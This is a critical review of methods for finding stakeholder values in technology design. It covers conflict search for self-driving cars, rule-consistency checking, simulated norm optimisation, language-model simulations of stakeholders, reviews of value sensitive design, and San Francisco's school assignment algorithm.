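Rakow and colleagues want to use conflicts of this kind to find out what people value. They offer their approach as a complement to value sensitive design and note that standards such as IEEE 7000 also call for more operational methods.

Rakow and colleagues first have to turn a value into a goal, which they do by adding an imaginary agent whose goals stand for the car's moral and social obligations. A value conflict is then a conflict between the car and this agent. However, the agent can't block the road, so the car can always ignore it. They leave open how often a car could do this and still count as respecting the value. They suggest quotas as an approximation, such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance travelled. But a car could meet this quota and still do all its most polluting driving in the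 same neighbourhood.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Developers write down rough, cautious assumptions about what stakeholders value.
2. They build a simple model of how the car and the people around it interact, giving each of them goals, beliefs and possible actions.
3. They search the model for conflicts, either by simulation or by reachability analysis, which works systematically through the states the model can reach.
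4. They discuss these conflicts with stakeholders, using descriptions, simulations or interactive demonstrations.
5. They revise the assumptions and the model, then repeat the search and the discussion until the model reflects stakeholders' expectations well enough.

Rakow and colleagues illustrate this with cyclists who feel intimidated when cars pass too closely. The developers would model the positions of the car and the cyclist, and the car's beliefs about safe distances. At first they would give the cyclist's comfort little weight, so that conflicts appear. Suppose the law requires a gap of 1.5 metres and the developers guess that cyclists feel uneasy below 2 metres (both figures are invented). The search would then find situations in which a car whose goal is to save time passes at 1.6 metres, which is legal but makes the cyclist uneasy. The developers would show these situations to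 cyclists, varying the lighting and the road surface. They could learn from the cyclists' reactions that splash water, noise and obstruction matter as well as distance.

This is a proposal with an illustration, not an experiment. Rakow and colleagues report no trial of the procedure with cyclists or anyone else.

Even in the illustration, the developers put comfort into the model at the start, and the cyclists bring up the splash water. The search only selects which situations to show them. It could be useful when a conflict involves several road users at once, because someone writing a value scenario by hand might never think of that conflict. For a simple overtake, though, developers might learn about puddles sooner by asking a few cyclists what they dislike about cars. A fair test would compare what the two approaches find.

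Once developers know about a conflict, they can change the car's actions, goals or beliefs. In the cyclist example, they could forbid close overtaking, let journeys take longer, or add sensors that recognise signs of discomfort. Rakow and colleagues say that any one of these changes can remove the conflict. This seems doubtful for the sensors, because a car that detects the conflict would still have to choose between a quick journey and the cyclist's comfort.

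### Checking rules for contradictions

More evidence supports a related method, which looks for conflicts between rules. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks rules of the form "when… then… unless". For example, when a user asks a care robot to open the curtains, the robot should open them, unless the user is undressed. SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural, the kinds of harm that the rules should prevent. The program translates the rules into logic and looks for situations in which a system can't obey them all.

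In one case, a rule requires the robot to call the emergency services when a smoke alarm goes off. Another forbids the call if a person is on the floor and hasn't agreed to it. Each rule is sensible alone, but they conflict when both conditions hold. The robot must then put either safety or autonomy first.

Some conflicts between rules depend on timing. Suppose one rule gives the robot 40 minutes to open the curtains, and ten minutes later another rule forbids it to open them for the next 30. The ban covers all the remaining time, so the robot has to break one of the rules. A 20-minute ban would have left it ten minutes to open the curtains and obey both rules.

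In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) tested the program on nine systems, including a care robot and a driver-monitoring system. Eight stakeholders, including an ethicist, a lawyer and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules and reviewed them by hand. The program still found 20 conflicts that arise only in particular situations, eight redundant rules and two cases where the rules stopped a system from doing its job. It also found 38 genuine gaps, where a system could obey every rule and still do something harmful, and raised six false alarms. Kolyakov and colleagues later reported only 40 problems in what seem to be the same 233 rules, without explaining the difference.

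This is fairly good evidence that logic can find conflicts that careful people miss. However, the stakeholders were co-authors of the study, and no comparison group reviewed the rules a second time without the program. The program can also look for a gap only if someone has already thought of the harm and described it. And it doesn't search for every type of situational conflict, so the rules may still be inconsistent even if it finds no conflicts.

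Finding a conflict doesn't ensure that the right people settle it. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) extended the program and applied it to sensors that monitor a patient's health. The program found a conflict when a patient restricts consent while the system is tracking vital signs outdoors. The new consent forbids the tracking, but stopping it would defeat the system's purpose.

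Two experts in software requirements and the system's engineer then discussed what to do. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would compromise the system. The three agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it, and they removed the rule that restricted outdoor tracking. No patient took part in the discussion, and a patient who withdrew consent because she didn't want to be recorded at all might not accept anonymous recording.

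### Scoring norms by the futures they produce

A norm, such as a tax rate or a traffic law, can serve a value to a greater or lesser degree. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, measure this by simulating what happens under the norm and scoring the outcome:

Algn(N, v) = E[f_v(out(P_N))]

- N is a set of norms with all their numbers filled in, such as a 20% tax rate.
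- v is the value, such as equality.
- P_N is a random path, meaning one possible future of the simulated society under those norms.
- out gives the final state of that path.
- f_v scores a state from −1 (strongly opposes the value) to 1 (strongly promotes it).
- E is the expected value, which the researchers estimate by averaging over many simulated paths.
- Algn is the resulting alignment of the norms with the value.

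If three simulated futures end with equality scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for example, the estimated alignment is 0.8.

The example is a society of 200 agents, ten of whom always try to evade tax. Each agent starts with random wealth between 0 and 100, and the program sorts the agents by wealth into five groups of 40. At every step the agents pay tax into a common fund, which grows by 5% before the program pays it back out. Four norms set each group's tax rate, each group's share of the fund, the chance of catching an evader (at most 50%) and the fine.

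Montes and Sierra define the two values like this:

equality = 1 − 2 × Gini index

fairness = 2 × (share of evaders in the poorest group) − 1

The Gini index measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same wealth, to 1. It starts at about a third, which gives an equality score of 0.34. About a fifth of the evaders start in the poorest group, as expected by chance, so fairness starts at −0.59.

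The researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the most promising candidates, to search for the best norms. They scored each candidate on 500 simulated futures of ten steps:

| What the search maximised | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting society) | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| The two scores multiplied together | 0.71 | 0.88 |
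| The lower of the two average scores | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The norms that are best for equality tax every group at between 20% and 35% and share out the fund fairly evenly, but they let most of the evaders become the richest people in the society. Whether this counts as a value conflict depends on the comparison. Equality and fairness are both higher than in the starting society, so a test for one value rising while the other falls would find no conflict. But switching from the best norms for fairness to the best norms for equality raises equality by 0.35 and lowers fairness by 1.21.

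The norms that are best for fairness take 1% from the poorest group and about 70% from the two richest, then give 42% of the fund to the middle group and only 2% to the poorest. Evaders who fall into the poorest group therefore tend to stay there. But that group has 40 members, and only ten people in the society evade tax, so at least 30 of its members are honest. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that these norms impoverish many law-abiding people. They don't affect the fairness score because it counts only evaders.

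Few people would call this fair, but the algorithm gave these norms 0.93 out of 1. The search has exposed a flaw in the definition of fairness, which is useful to learn before adopting a policy, but a person has to look at the results to see the problem.

Montes and Sierra calculate each norm's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, to see which norms matter most. They add the norms one at a time in every possible order and average the difference each norm makes. For equality, the tax rates account for 0.50 of the total improvement of 0.61. For fairness, the way the fund is shared out contributes 0.45, about as much as catching evaders (0.46) or fining them (0.42). This could help a designer notice that a policy against tax evasion relies heavily on a norm that also affects honest people.

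When two values favour different norms, the designer has to choose a compromise. Maximising the product of the scores favours norms that do well on both values, while maximising the lower score favours norms that keep the worse-scoring value as high as possible. Switching from the first compromise to the second raises equality by 0.03 and lowers fairness by 0.14. The simulation results don't determine which compromise is better. Maximising the lower score also splits the society into two clusters, one with less than 50 units of wealth and one with more, a division that can't be seen from the equality score of 0.74.

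Montes and Sierra call their example a toy. Its agents don't make decisions, so an honest agent never starts evading taxes, even at a 72% rate. The formula also scores only the final state, so a policy that caused nine steps of hardship could still receive the highest score if everyone recovered by the tenth. They point out that a designer could average the scores over the whole path instead.

### What somebody has to write down first

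All these methods need each value expressed as a measurable goal or a precise rule. Montes and Sierra say their method can't work with a value until the designer has defined it as a function. In *On three ethical aspects involved in using agent-based social simulation for policy-making*, Perello-Moragues, Noriega and colleagues turn "social justice" into indicators for a model of city water policy, such as the share of income that households spend on utilities and the percentage of households using less than 100 litres of water per person per day. They stress that the choice of indicators determines both what the value means and what the model contains. A family that can't afford to shower and a family that is proud of saving water could score the same on the second indicator.

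No one can check a fairness score the way they can check a thermometer, against other instruments and well-tested physics, and a formalised value can also fail in practice.

*HM-Req* (Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser, 2026) compares the names of values, which avoids having to define a goal. Each stakeholder picks one of Schwartz's values for a planned feature, and a program measures how far apart the choices are on his map. For a system that tracks factory workers by GPS, a worker's "freedom" and a manager's "authority" get a conflict score of 0.55 out of 1, in the highest quarter of possible scores. The manager's "authority" and the product owner's concern for workers' health get about 0.27. The calculation is quick, but it uses only the names, so "freedom" and "authority" would also score 0.55 for a suggestion box. *HM-Req* calls the score a naive baseline and recommends using it to decide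 what to discuss first.

Like a simulation, a solver can't find a conflict over something the model leaves out. For example, a proof that a car never passes a cyclist at less than 2 metres doesn't rule out the car soaking a cyclist from 2.5 metres away.

Rakow and colleagues accept that designers can't foresee every relevant value. They suggest that cars keep records after launch and that people report behaviour they dislike. But designers may also fail to foresee what the cars need to record. If a car records only speed and distance, developers may be unable to explain a cyclist's complaint. They would then have to start recording the state of the road as well and wait for another complaint.

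## Simulated people built with language models

Solvers and agent-based models can only work with values someone has already written down as goals, rules or numbers. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learns from a large amount of text, including people's arguments and complaints about technology. Some researchers use language models to sort what real people have said or to coach designers. Others have the model play the people a technology might affect, partly in the hope of finding concerns the designers hadn't thought of.

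### How a language model plays a stakeholder

A program sends the language model a written description of a person and a situation, known as a prompt, and asks what the person says or does next. For Rosa, the cook in the invented TrayCheck example, the prompt might have four parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Persona | Rosa has cooked at the school for 19 years and is proud of her lentil stew |
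| Situation | The head teacher can now see a popularity score for every dish |
| Memory | Last week the stew had the lowest score in the district |
| What others have said | A pupil's father wants the menu to follow the scores |

The model might write that Rosa asks who scored the stew, or that she threatens to resign. The program saves this reply in Rosa's memory and adds it to the prompts of the other simulated people who would hear it, so the father's next message can respond to it.

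In a rule-based model such as the refugee simulation, agents choose only from acts that a programmer has listed, so Rosa could threaten to resign only if that were on the list. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) compares rule-based agents with agents run by language models. Language models are more flexible when people's behaviour is hard to define with strict rules, and they may pick up unspoken social norms. But anyone can inspect an agent's rules, whereas it is hard to trace why a language model gave a particular reply. Language models are also likely to fail in situations that their training text doesn't cover, which is a serious limitation when the technology is new.

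Testing a single assumption is also harder. A modeller can change one disputed link in the refugee model and run it again, but changing a few words of Rosa's persona could alter her replies in ways nobody intended. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), a simple persona changed how much risk the agents took.

### A simulated online community

*Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022) is an early example. People who set up an online community can rarely foresee how hundreds of strangers will behave in it, and often write rules only after something has gone wrong. Park and colleagues built SimReddit, a tool that fills a planned Reddit forum with invented users.

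The designer supplies the forum's purpose, its rules and about ten personas, such as a tennis fan or a struggling musician. GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020, expands these to 1,000. To generate a post, the program gives GPT-3 one persona, the purpose and the rules. For a reply, it adds the conversation so far.

The rules influence the simulated users without binding them. One persona, "a bully and a troll", called impressionist painters idiots. When the designer added the rule "be kind", the same persona wrote that it didn't like them much but could see why others might. Designers can also insert a troll or a moderator into a conversation, or generate several ways it might continue.

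Park and colleagues first tested whether the conversations were believable. They chose 50 forums that people had created after GPT-3's release, so that the model couldn't simply repeat them. Participants in four groups of 50 saw pairs of conversations, one real and one fake, and tried to pick the real one:

| Source of the fake conversations | Wrong choices |
|---|---|
| SimReddit | 41% |
| SimReddit without personas | 34% |
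| Paid workers writing as forum members | 32% |
| SimReddit without the forum's purpose and rules | 21% |

Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so the fakes were fairly convincing, and more convincing than fakes written by people. But a simulated forum could contain only believable posts and still miss the dispute that later drives members away from the real one. To test for this, the researchers would have had to list the conflicts in each real forum and count how many also appeared in the simulation.

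They then asked 16 people who had designed or moderated online communities to plan a new forum. All 16 saw something unexpected in the simulation, and 15 revised their plans. One person planning a forum about events in Pittsburgh saw simulated users looking for friends to go with. A man planning a forum on urban exploration realised that taunts about avoiding dangerous places could easily turn misogynistic.

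Park and colleagues suggest that the posts worked by reminding designers of behaviour they had seen before, and that the posts may do this better than a checklist. This is plausible, but the study had no group that used a checklist.

The simulation also gave mixed results on Covid-19, a subject new to GPT-3 because its training text predated the pandemic. The model produced a plausible argument about Covid vaccines, apparently by treating Covid as something like flu. For a forum about long Covid, it had too little relevant information and wrote nothing meaningful. Current models were trained on text about Covid, but a team inventing something with no close precedent would have the same problem.

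### Planning an evacuation at Carnegie Mellon

Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, describe a longer project at Carnegie Mellon University. From May 2024 to August 2025 they worked with a university emergency preparedness team, mainly with five of its members. The team had been planning from experience and discussion, without simulations. After some initial interviews, the researchers went through five design phases:

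| Phase | Agents | What the agents did | How the staff responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Misread a lockdown announcement and spread rumours online | Doubted it was useful, because they couldn't check it against real behaviour |
| 2 | 500 | Left a graduation ceremony | Asked for aisles, bottlenecks, volunteers and people with disabilities |
| 3 | 3,000 | Left a realistic stadium with these features | Used recordings to train volunteers |
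| 4 | About 13,000 | Left in groups with family and friends | Agreed that an ordinary departure looked right |
| 5 | About 13,000 | Responded to severe weather and bomb threats | Adopted two proposals and began reviewing a third |

In the final version, GPT-4.1 received a description of each agent's surroundings and any messages from the agent's group, then chose one of twelve destinations for the agent. It also wrote messages to the agent's family or friends. Fixed rules then moved the agents, slowing them down in dense crowds. Agents with accessibility needs normally moved at two thirds of the usual speed. If a volunteer recommended a different exit, the whole group had a 50% chance of stopping to reconsider.

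In the severe weather simulation, opening an unused exit in the stadium's north-west corner let 80% of people leave in 23% less time. Repositioning the volunteers, one of the staff's first ideas, made little difference. The university began reviewing whether opening the exit was feasible.

The staff adopted the other two proposals. They revised the training so that volunteers would guide distant groups as well as nearby ones when a threat affects one part of the stadium, and they wrote different procedures for different emergencies. Some changes were hard to implement fully because the police take charge during a bomb threat.

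The benefit of the extra exit probably comes largely from the stadium's layout and the walking rules, so a conventional agent-based model might have shown it too. Li and colleagues recommend comparing the two approaches but didn't do so. They could check the simulation only against an ordinary departure, when nobody was frightened. They also haven't shown that the new procedures make people safer.

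The flawed early versions of the simulation are more interesting for value sensitive design. One staff member saw all the agents walking at the same speed and asked about people with disabilities who might need an exit with a ramp. Another pointed out that graduates would want to find their relatives in the crowd, and a colleague added that families would meet at landmarks, such as a goal post. The staff had not mentioned families or landmarks when they first discussed what the simulation needed. Li and colleagues call these "fix-it" responses and advise researchers to ask what is missing rather than whether the simulation is correct.

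Their article gives two accounts of how the researchers learned that the simulation had left out families. In one, a staff member raised the issue after seeing a version with only students. In the other, the researchers noticed it when they watched the real ceremony in May 2025, where more than half of those attending were family or friends and the worst congestion was near the family seating. Both may have contributed, but if the observation came first, the flawed simulation contributed less to the discovery.

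On either account, the information about families came from real people, not from the simulated students. Crude mock-ups also prompt people to correct them, so the project doesn't show that a language model was necessary. Li and colleagues argue that socially plausible behaviour provokes richer criticism, but they had no simpler simulation for comparison. The corrections also came from staff, and a student who uses a wheelchair might have objected to something that none of them noticed.

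### How closely simulated stakeholders match real ones

A direct test would be to ask real and simulated stakeholders the same questions about a technology and compare the concerns each group raises. The closest evidence from 2025 and 2026 is less direct.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran surveys of 250 people in the United States about privacy and drones to study participants who use a chatbot to answer survey questions. The suspected AI answers were longer and more detailed than the human ones. They also cite earlier research in which language models gave less varied and more positive answers than people. A designer who relied on such answers might miss some people's objections.

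But nobody had asked the chatbot to play a particular person, and it might have done better with a detailed persona. Xu and Malkin also couldn't be certain which answers came from AI. Suspected AI use ranged from under 10% on one recruitment site to over 80% on another, so the suspected AI answers and the rest came largely from different groups of people. This could explain some of the difference in length and detail.

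*Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) proposes a check that doesn't require any human answers. The people who will use the results say in advance where they expect groups to differ, and researchers see whether the simulated opinions fit. In one experiment, they expected men and women to differ on abortion but not on plain facts, such as whether a circle is round:

| Model | Gender difference on plain facts | Gender difference on abortion |
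|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (three set-ups) | Yes | Yes |
| Titan | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral | No | No |

"Yes" means a statistically significant difference. None of the seven set-ups met both expectations. Some produced a false disagreement about plain facts, while others showed almost no disagreement about abortion. The check depends on the quality of the expectations, which could themselves be stereotypes, and current models are much more capable than these. The check still takes little effort and can catch an obviously unsuitable model.

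A simulated person may also fail to hold the values in its persona. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave agents value profiles based on the World Values Survey, an international study of what people believe and care about. The agents, which ran on three models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then discussed 15 topics in areas such as work, technology and education. In nearly half of the cases, the agents failed from the outset to show their assigned values. A researcher who sets up a debate between a traditionalist and a liberal may therefore get two versions of the model's own default views.

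A simulated group may reach a realistic result in an unrealistic way. The agent pairs in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* moved towards their partners' choices about as much as people do, but showed little of the mutual adjustment seen in human pairs. Their statements about who was responsible also had little connection with how they had compromised. If a simulated Rosa and a simulated head teacher agreed to ignore the popularity scores, their conversation would be poor evidence of what the real people would find hard to give up.

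These results are a good reason not to use simulated people to estimate how many stakeholders share a concern. They matter less if a team only wants suggestions of possible concerns, because the team needs to see a concern only once to ask real people about it.

### Flattened groups, stereotypes and consent

Simulated people can hide differences within a group. Suppose eight out of 100 pupils would strongly object to TrayCheck's alerts to parents. If a language model gives every simulated pupil a typical answer, there may be no objections, and the alerts will stay below even a strict 5% threshold for value dams. Simulating 1,000 pupils instead of 100 may not help, because the same model writes all their answers.

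In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this problem by dividing their simulated interviewees between two companies' models and basing personas within the same group on different published research. This should make the answers more varied, but not necessarily in the ways real people vary.

A related objection is that simulated people repeat stereotypes. A model playing a homeless teenager may draw more on what other people have written about homeless teenagers than on what those teenagers have written themselves. Park and colleagues left race and gender out of SimReddit's interface partly for this reason. They also warn that women and minorities are often silenced online, so a model may have learned to leave them out. *PersonaCite* (2026) cites similar criticism from researchers who study users, including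 that simulated users may reflect a Western cultural bias and rarely capture unpredictable behaviour.

A language model's bias can occasionally be useful. The designer of a forum needs to see how a bigot might behave there, and GPT-3's training data included many examples of bigotry. But a designer who wants to know what the targets of that bigotry need should ask real people who have been targeted.

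Better models might reduce these problems, but they wouldn't answer the objection about consent. A real participant can refuse to take part, withdraw a remark or complain if the designers ignore it. One of the homeless young people in Seattle felt less safe when others knew where she or he felt safe, and a simulated teenager has no such reason to withhold that information. However accurate the simulation is, a simulated parent can't consent to cameras on behalf of a real one, and a company doesn't become accountable to anyone by consulting 1,000 simulated parents.

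The same difficulty arises when a program also generates the list of stakeholders. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) describes such a program for AI products. For a system that determines whether a patient needs surgery, it generates stakeholders such as doctors and patients, lists the risks each would see, and explains where their views conflict. This could give a team a quick first draft. But a language model wrote both sides of the conflict, and no patient has had a chance to reject the views it attributes to patients.

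Li and colleagues cite Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (*'Simulacrum of Stories'*, 2024) among the critics who warn that simulations can make speculation look concrete and give decision makers misplaced confidence.

### Practising before real interviews

Many researchers argue that simulated people should prepare designers for conversations with real people, not replace those conversations. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, suggest using language models to organise the issues before stakeholders meet. They say that designers typically need direct contact to learn about informal workarounds, incentives and time pressure. But they allow a language model to stand in when direct contact is difficult, and a busy company could easily use this exception to avoid direct contact every time.

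Zhang and colleagues tested Rehearsim, a tool that simulates interviewees so that researchers can prepare for interviews. Twenty-one researchers with experience of qualitative studies each brought or drafted an interview plan and tried it out on the simulated interviewees. Seventeen revised their plans.

One researcher was studying why people use AI for some tasks and not others. She hadn't considered interviewing people who avoid AI until Rehearsim suggested them as a group. Another, who was studying how people react when AI agents misbehave, noticed a missing value herself, much as the staff at Carnegie Mellon noticed the missing ramp. None of the simulated interviewees had mentioned accountability, so she added a question about the designers' responsibility.

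The simulated interviewees often gave such full and articulate answers that a vague question could appear to work well. Nine of the 21 researchers said the practice interviews were too easy or not realistically difficult. A researcher who works with deaf and hard-of-hearing people found their language too advanced for her to practise rephrasing her questions.

The researchers also treated the answers differently because they knew the answers came from AI. One dismissed a surprising theme that she would probably have pursued with a real person. Another worried that she would go into real interviews with the simulated themes already in mind. If both reactions are common, researchers could overlook the most original suggestions and become more attached to the predictable ones.

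The researchers generally rated their plans more highly afterwards, but these ratings are weak evidence of improvement. Zhang and colleagues compared the ratings with the revisions on eight aspects of each plan, such as its breadth and the clarity of its questions. The two matched in only 52% of the 168 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.14. In 70 comparisons, a researcher's rating had changed without a corresponding revision. The study also ended before any real interviews, so it can't show whether the new plans would draw out more from people. It didn't include a group who simply asked a colleague for comments.

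In *A Retrieval-Augmented Automated Stakeholder for Requirements Elicitation Education* (2026), students interviewed both an automated stakeholder and people invited to play the role. The students found the invited people realistic and close to professional practice. The automated stakeholder was faster, more consistent and always available, and students often suggested using it for practice before real interviews. But its speed and availability would also tempt a team with a deadline to skip the real interviews.

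The evidence so far supports using simulated people to practise and to look for gaps in a plan, though it doesn't show that they work better than a colleague or a checklist. A team could write down the simulated concerns before its first real interview, start that interview with open questions, and bring up the simulated concerns only at the end. It would then know which concerns real people raised unprompted, which they recognised only when asked, and which the simulation missed.

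## How well these tools find the values that matter later

A team could also test any other discovery tool by writing down the concerns found before launch, then comparing them with the concerns people have once they live with the technology.

### A test with a sealed list

Suppose the makers of TrayCheck, the invented canteen system, write down 20 concerns before launch and leave the list with someone outside the company. The entries have to be specific, because a word like "autonomy" would match almost any later complaint. Two years later, researchers who haven't seen the list interview pupils, parents and cooks. They find ten serious concerns, six of which are on the list, so the team foresaw 60% of them.

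This score falls when a team prevents the concerns it foresees. If a second team foresees the same six concerns and redesigns the system to prevent them all, only the other four arise in use. None of these is on the team's list, so it scores zero despite doing better work than the first team. The test therefore also needs a comparison, ideally with the same product built by a team that didn't use the tool.

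Winkler (2023), in *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering*, counts more than 18 frameworks for bringing values into technology design. He points out that nobody has compared them by developing the same software with each in parallel. Researchers usually rely on case studies instead.

The test should also distinguish concerns that a team missed from those that didn't exist yet. If parents start to worry about insurers only because of a scandal three years after launch, the interviews before launch may have been good. Repeating the interviews at launch and every year afterwards would help show when a concern appeared.

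None of the reviews of value sensitive design described below reports a study that compared a list of values made before launch with the concerns that arose after it. Two projects come closer to making that comparison. One is an algorithm for recruiting new Wikipedia editors, which Zhu and colleagues designed with an adapted form of value sensitive design. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021) describes the project. Zhu's team found that the community accepted the algorithm and thought it helpful, but the team hadn't anticipated that only the more experienced newcomers would contribute more as a result.

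The other project is One Laptop Per Child, which Morgan Ames studied. Its founders intended the laptops to encourage productivity, but people used them more for consumption. This shows that good intentions can fail. It doesn't test a discovery tool, because it compares actual use with what the founders intended rather than with a forecast.

### What reviewers found when they counted projects

Winkler and Spiekermann (2018), in *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, reviewed publications from 1996 to 2016. They found 219 papers they could read, of which 106 didn't apply any of the three kinds of investigation. The remaining 113 divided as follows:

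| What the paper did | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only worked out what certain values mean | 63 | 56% |
| Contributed to a particular method | 22 | 19% |
| Proposed an extension of the approach | 11 | 10% |
| Developed technology using conceptual, empirical and technical investigations | 17 | 15% |

A paper that only analyses a concept has no product people could later complain about. So at most a small part of this literature could have supplied the evidence the sealed-list test requires.

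Even the 17 complete projects often left out details that another team would need to repeat the work:

| What the project reported | Projects out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Technical measures to address the values | 17 |
| Empirical methods that others could reproduce | 11 |
| Possible harms and benefits | 9 |
| Demographic data on the people who took part | 7 |
| Possible value tensions | 7 |
| Going back to an earlier investigation | 4 |
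| A specific or reproducible way of finding stakeholders | 3 |
| A structured method for dealing with tensions | 1 |

The only structured method was value dams and flows. Most of the 17 projects took their technical measures from existing features and relied mainly on the authors' own knowledge to match those features with values.

These figures may make the projects look worse than they were, because researchers don't report everything they do in one article. OneBusAway, for example, is among the 17 but not among the three that reported how they found stakeholders, although Watkins described its stakeholder analysis in detail elsewhere. Still, nobody can test a procedure that its users haven't written down. Winkler and Spiekermann ask experienced researchers to publish more examples of good practice and to evaluate their long-term effects.

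*Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, by Christina Cociancig and Hendrik Heuer (February 2026), reviews 37 studies selected from 474 search results and covers only AI systems. Of the 37 studies, 34 (92%) included a conceptual investigation and 21 (57%) included all three kinds of investigation. Only one reported repeating any phase of the design.

The rise from 15% to 57% partly reflects a difference in which papers the reviewers counted. Winkler and Spiekermann's 113 papers include 33 about methods and extensions, while Cociancig and Heuer excluded papers that altered the approach. Without those 33, the earlier share would be 17 out of 80, or 21%. The gap is still large, but some of it may come from how reviewers classify the work. Van Grondelle, Smit and colleagues (2026) note in *Practitioner-oriented Conceptualization of the three VSD Investigation Types*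 that the boundaries between the three kinds of investigation are unclear.

Cociancig and Heuer also compare their results with two earlier reviews. One of these, Gerdes and Frandsen (2023), concluded that researchers in the field as a whole neglected technical investigations. Cociancig and Heuer couldn't confirm this for AI, but they found that many AI researchers described their technical work in vague terms such as "prototype developments", or said they had translated values into requirements but didn't explain how. A project can therefore count as complete even if readers can't tell how its values affected the product.

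Sadek and colleagues (2023) criticised value sensitive design for often starting from ready-made lists of values instead of asking stakeholders. Cociancig and Heuer say they found no general preference for either approach among the AI studies. Their results are less clear, since they also report that, for most values, researchers drew on the literature or their own views more often than on stakeholders.

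Both the reviews and the projects could overlook values that concern whole communities. Long, Novak and Walsh (2025), in *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, began with 819 articles on AI in healthcare, of which only nine qualified for a full reading. Most of the nine focused on values for individuals or professional practice, such as trust and autonomy, and contained little about equity, justice or employees' wellbeing.

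Academic reviews also can't show how often companies use these tools. *Values in Design Methodologies for AI* (2021) looked at the design methodologies practitioners follow and found that few of them applied value sensitive design, though this had begun to change.

### The San Francisco school assignment algorithm

In the best-documented failure in this literature, the system's designers had named the right values. San Francisco has a long history of segregated neighbourhoods, so sending children to the nearest school produces segregated schools. In 2011 the San Francisco Unified School District introduced an algorithm that let families apply to any school in the city. The district's first goal was to "reverse the trend of racial isolation" and stop concentrating underserved students in the same schools. It also wanted equal access to opportunities and a transparent process.

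Each family ranked as many schools as it liked. Elementary schools gave priority first to the brothers and sisters of current pupils, then to children from the neighbourhoods whose schools had the lowest test scores. The district used a variant of an algorithm known as top trading cycles, which in its basic form works like this:

1. Each child points to their favourite school that still has places.
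2. Each of these schools points to the remaining child with the highest priority there.
3. Following the arrows eventually leads round in a loop. Every child in the loop gets a place at the school they are pointing to.
4. The program removes those children and places, then repeats the process with everyone who is left.

Suppose Ana has top priority at Pine School and Ben has top priority at Oak, but each prefers the other school. The arrows run from Ana to Oak, to Ben, to Pine and back to Ana, so the children in effect swap priorities and both get their first choice.

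Economists have proved that this algorithm is efficient, meaning that no child could get a school they prefer without another child getting one they like less. They have also proved that it is strategy-proof, meaning that a family can't get a better result by submitting a false ranking. In theory, parents without the time or contacts to work out a strategy would not be at a disadvantage.

In December 2018 the city's Board of Education concluded that the system wasn't working. Segregation had increased since 2011, many schools were more segregated than the neighbourhoods around them, and parents were frustrated. The board voted to stop using the algorithm and design a new system. The district was still working on the replacement when Robertson and colleagues wrote their study.

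To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers analysed the district's policy documents, interviewed 13 parents and read 128 posts in which Reddit users described their own experience. They also examined the applications of 4,594 children who were due to start kindergarten in 2017. They grouped the district's aims into four values and identified the assumptions behind each:

| Value | Why the system should have served it | What designers assumed | What happened |
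|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, predictability and simplicity | The procedure is exact, so the district can explain every result | Families can find the explanation, understand it and trust it | Parents found the information confusing, and some tried to game the system |
| Equity and diversity | Any child can apply anywhere, and underserved children get priority | All families can take part equally | Time, language, money and travel limited some families' choices |
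| Good schools | Schools improve by competing for applicants | Families judge quality accurately, and schools can afford to respond | Reputation and stereotypes drove demand, and underserved schools lacked resources to attract families |
| Community and continuity | Siblings and local children get priority | Schools have enough room for them | Families near popular schools had no guarantee of a place |

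### How the assumptions failed

On paper, the priority for underserved children worked as its designers intended. In 2017, 96% of the children who had it got their first choice, compared with 58% of other children. But the children with priority enrolled in schools with weaker results. On average, 45.0% of third graders at the schools they joined met the state's English standard, compared with 57.2% at the schools other children joined.

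A priority helps a child get into a school only if the family lists that school. One parent of a child with special needs had no car. A district counsellor had suggested a school three blocks uphill, and the parent couldn't imagine getting the child there in the rain. Earlier research also suggests that low-income families and families of colour may care more about whether a school is nearby or has pupils of a similar background. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council had warned that Black pupils still faced racism in racially diverse classrooms, so a higher-scoring school wasn't necessarily a better place for them.

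If families from different groups rank different schools, an efficient algorithm will reproduce that separation in its assignments. In the extreme case, every family in two segregated neighbourhoods ranks its local school first and both schools have enough room. The algorithm then gives every child their first choice and leaves both schools completely segregated. Robertson and colleagues cite Zoë Hitzig, who argues that matching algorithms rest on an unacknowledged moral assumption that the ideal outcome is to satisfy preferences. In San Francisco, this assumption conflicted with the district's first goal.

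The district also based priority on a child's address rather than race. Only 53% of Black applicants qualified, so the priority could do little to racially integrate the other 47%.

Transparency failed for a different reason. None of the parents interviewed felt that they clearly understood the algorithm, and people called it "the lottery", although it used chance only to break ties. Other parents gave them contradictory advice. Some people told one parent to list as many schools as possible, while others told her that listing only two would improve her chances. The second piece of advice is wrong for a strategy-proof algorithm and could leave a child at a school the family never considered.

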